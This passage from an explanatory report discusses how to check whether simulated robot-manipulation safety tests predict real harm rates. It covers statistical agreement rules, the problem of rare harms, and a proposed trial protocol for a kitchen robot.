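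Rollouts in the same room share its lighting, table and other features, so their outcomes are not independent. If harm rates average 0.1% across environments, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the 200,000 rollouts would measure the average for environments of this kind only about as precisely as 80,000 rollouts each run in a different environment.

Published rollouts would supply only the real-world data. Testing transfer would also require rebuilding the environments in simulation, which takes scans of the rooms, the weights of the objects and the exact version of each policy. This information would be much easier to collect during the tests than afterwards. The logs also need to include the number of attempts without incident and every time an operator stopped the robot before anything broke.

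Earlier projects offer precedents for pooling robot tests, though not for pooling records of harm. *RoboArena* (2025), whose results Kim and colleagues compared with their simulator's, argues for using many independent testers instead of one standard laboratory. It combined more than 600 real episodes from seven universities, where evaluators compared pairs of policies without knowing which was which. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes another large programme of real-robot tests.

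Those evaluators chose their own tasks, which gives useful variety for ranking policies by general ability but is a problem for measuring harm, because people may avoid tasks they expect to break glass. The researchers also collected preferences between policies, which can't be converted into a harm rate. A pooled safety log needs some randomly chosen tasks and one definition of each harm. Without shared definitions, a laboratory that logs every bumped cup will look more dangerous than one that logs only breakages.

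*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that telling two simulated-to-real correlations apart takes several hundred paired trials, and concludes that this should be done through a shared benchmark, not a single paper. The case for a shared benchmark is even stronger for rare harms.

### Deciding how close is close enough

Once researchers have a simulated rate and a real one, they need a rule for saying whether the two agree. Zhao and colleagues propose a formal one for self-driving cars. If θ̂ˢ is the failure rate estimated from simulated scenarios and θ̂ʳ the rate estimated from real ones, the simulator passes when

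Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α.

The simulated and real estimates must differ by less than a tolerance ε, with confidence of at least 1 − α. Their difference combines random error in each estimate with the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the random error in the simulated estimate.

In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They set ε at two percentage points and α at 5%. The confidence is 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the simulated runs produces 102 near misses in 4,000 (2.55%) and raises the confidence to 91%, but the simulator still fails. An improved simulator gives 58 near misses in 2,000 (2.9%) and a confidence just above 95%, so it passes.

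The confidence rose from 83% to 91% mostly because the simulated rate moved closer to the real one. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the confidence only to 84%. Repeating the test until the simulator passes is also risky, because every attempt uses the same 500 real scenarios. A team that keeps adjusting its simulator to match them will also match whatever was unusual about that sample.

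After the simulator passes, 50,000 simulated runs in the example put the simulator's near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%, with 95% confidence. Based on the 500 real scenarios, the real rate could still be anywhere from about 1.8% to 5%.

The rule fails for rare harms for the same reason as the paired correction. If the real rate is one in 1,000, 500 real scenarios have a 61% chance of containing no harm, and a simulator that cannot produce the harm would then pass at any tolerance. Zhao and colleagues write that failing the test is good evidence of a problem, but that passing it cannot prove a simulator faithful, which also requires evidence about its physics and how carefully people built it. They leave a version that can handle rare failures to future work.

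They also point out that relative error often matters more than absolute error, and that two similar rates can come from very different failures. A tolerance of two percentage points is reasonable when the harm rate is 3%, but at 0.1% a simulator that never shows any harm would pass. A better rule for rare harms would require the real rate to be within a factor of two of the simulated one. Even if the simulator were exactly right, a test would need about 18 real harms to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rates are that close. That means about 1,800 real trials at a harm rate of 1% and 18,000 at 0.1%.

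### A protocol for one robot and four policies

One laboratory could carry out the following plan, which combines several of these designs. The task is putting glasses and mugs on a shelf, and the thresholds are suggestions.

1. Choose the harm rate that matters before choosing the number of trials. Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, does this in an example about automatic brakes, which must not brake by mistake more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. A kitchen robot could have a similar limit, based on how often people break things while doing the same job.

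2. Define the harms in numbers. An object falls at least five centimetres, tilts more than 45 degrees or spills more than 10 millilitres, or the force sensor in the robot's wrist reads more than 20 newtons. The simulator should compute the wrist reading too, and not a contact force that nobody can measure on the real arm.

3. Score both sides with the same program. Cameras track the real objects, and the simulated positions get the same sampling rate and a similar amount of measurement error. Because people and monitors can count different events as harm, a person also scores 200 clips from each side without seeing the program's verdicts. In *PhAIL*, automatic and human labels disagreed in about 40% of episodes, so this check is worth the trouble.

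4. Measure one correction factor while harm is common. Each policy gets 100 real trials with a crowded shelf, where perhaps 20 end in harm. The factor is the real harm rate divided by the simulated one, calculated from all four policies together. Nobody may change it, or the simulator, after this step.

5. Register the predictions. The team runs 10,000 ordinary simulated scenes per policy and flags the 5% with the most harm, averaged over the policies. It then publishes a dated file listing the scenes, the types of harm it expects from each policy, the policies' order and their corrected harm rates.

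6. Run the hardware trials. Every policy attempts the same 300 flagged and 700 unflagged scenes, in random order, and the operator doesn't know which policy is running. The team reports emergency stops separately, and also records whether the robot touched anything, so that an inactive policy doesn't pass for a careful one.

The plan requires 4,400 real trials. At two minutes each, they would take about 150 hours, or roughly a month's work with one robot. If harm rates were similar to those in the flagged-scenes example, the plan would have about a 64% chance of detecting a twofold difference between two policies and a 98% chance of detecting a threefold one. The experiment should therefore compare policies that differ substantially in safety, because otherwise their ranking would be mostly noise.

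The team should also write down in advance what would count as failure.

| Kind of transfer | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Mode | More than a quarter of a policy's real harms are of a type it never caused in simulation |
| Rank, across policies | Two policies whose real harm rates clearly differ are in the opposite order in simulation |
| Rank, across scenes | The real harm rate in flagged scenes is less than five times the rate in unflagged ones |
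| Frequency | The corrected simulated rate lies outside the real 95% interval for at least two of the four policies |

If the corrected rates were exactly right and the four results were independent, the frequency criterion would reject the simulator only 1.4% of the time. It is easier to accept an inaccurate simulator by mistake, because a very wide real interval includes almost any prediction. A policy's result should therefore count as inconclusive if the top of the real interval is more than five times the bottom, or if no harm occurs in either the real or the simulated trials. The team could pair each real trial with its simulated run and apply the correction that Badithela and colleagues used, but the real results should decide whether the simulator passed.

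The registered file should also include harms too rare to appear in 4,400 trials, such as a breakage the simulator predicts will happen once in 20,000 attempts. The fleet of a thousand household robots imagined earlier could test that prediction within a few weeks if someone kept honest records.
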